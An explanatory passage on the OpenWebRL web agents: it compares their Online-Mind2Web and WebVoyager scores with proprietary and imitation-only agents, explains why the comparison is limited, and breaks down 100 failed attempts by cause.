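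For live websites, *OpenWebRL* includes a direct comparison with proprietary systems:

| Agent | Steps allowed | Online-Mind2Web (%) | WebVoyager (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebRL-8B | 50 | 69.7 | 74.6 |
| OpenWebRL-4B | 30 | 67.0 | 74.1 |
| OpenAI computer-use-preview | 100 | 58.3 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5 with marked screenshots | 100 | 57.7 | 90.6 |
| Gemini computer-use-preview | 100 | 57.3 | 88.6 |
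| MolmoWeb-8B, imitation only | 100 | 35.3 | 78.2 |
| Fara-7B, imitation only | 100 | 34.1 | 73.5 |

The small open agents lead on Online-Mind2Web, but GPT-5 and Gemini are far ahead on WebVoyager. The scores of the proprietary and imitation-only agents come from other papers, and the websites may have changed between the tests. All three proprietary systems date from 2025, and their makers have since released stronger models. The table therefore shows that open training caught up with some of the 2025 systems on one benchmark, but not how far behind it is at the end of 2026.

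The gap to the imitation-only agents also needs careful interpretation. OpenWebRL's 4B agent imitated only 412 trajectories, while MolmoWeb learned from more than 278,000 and Fara from more than 123,000. But the OpenWebRL agent's base model, Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, scored 32.0% on Online-Mind2Web before any of this training, almost as much as Fara scored after being trained.

Better training can remove only some of the remaining failures. OpenWebRL examines 100 failed attempts by the 4B agent, of which 51 were mainly due to blocked access or other environment problems. Another 27 came from faulty reasoning or losing track of the task's conditions, and 13 from misreading the screen or clicking in the wrong place. The other nine were due to problems with the task or the judge.
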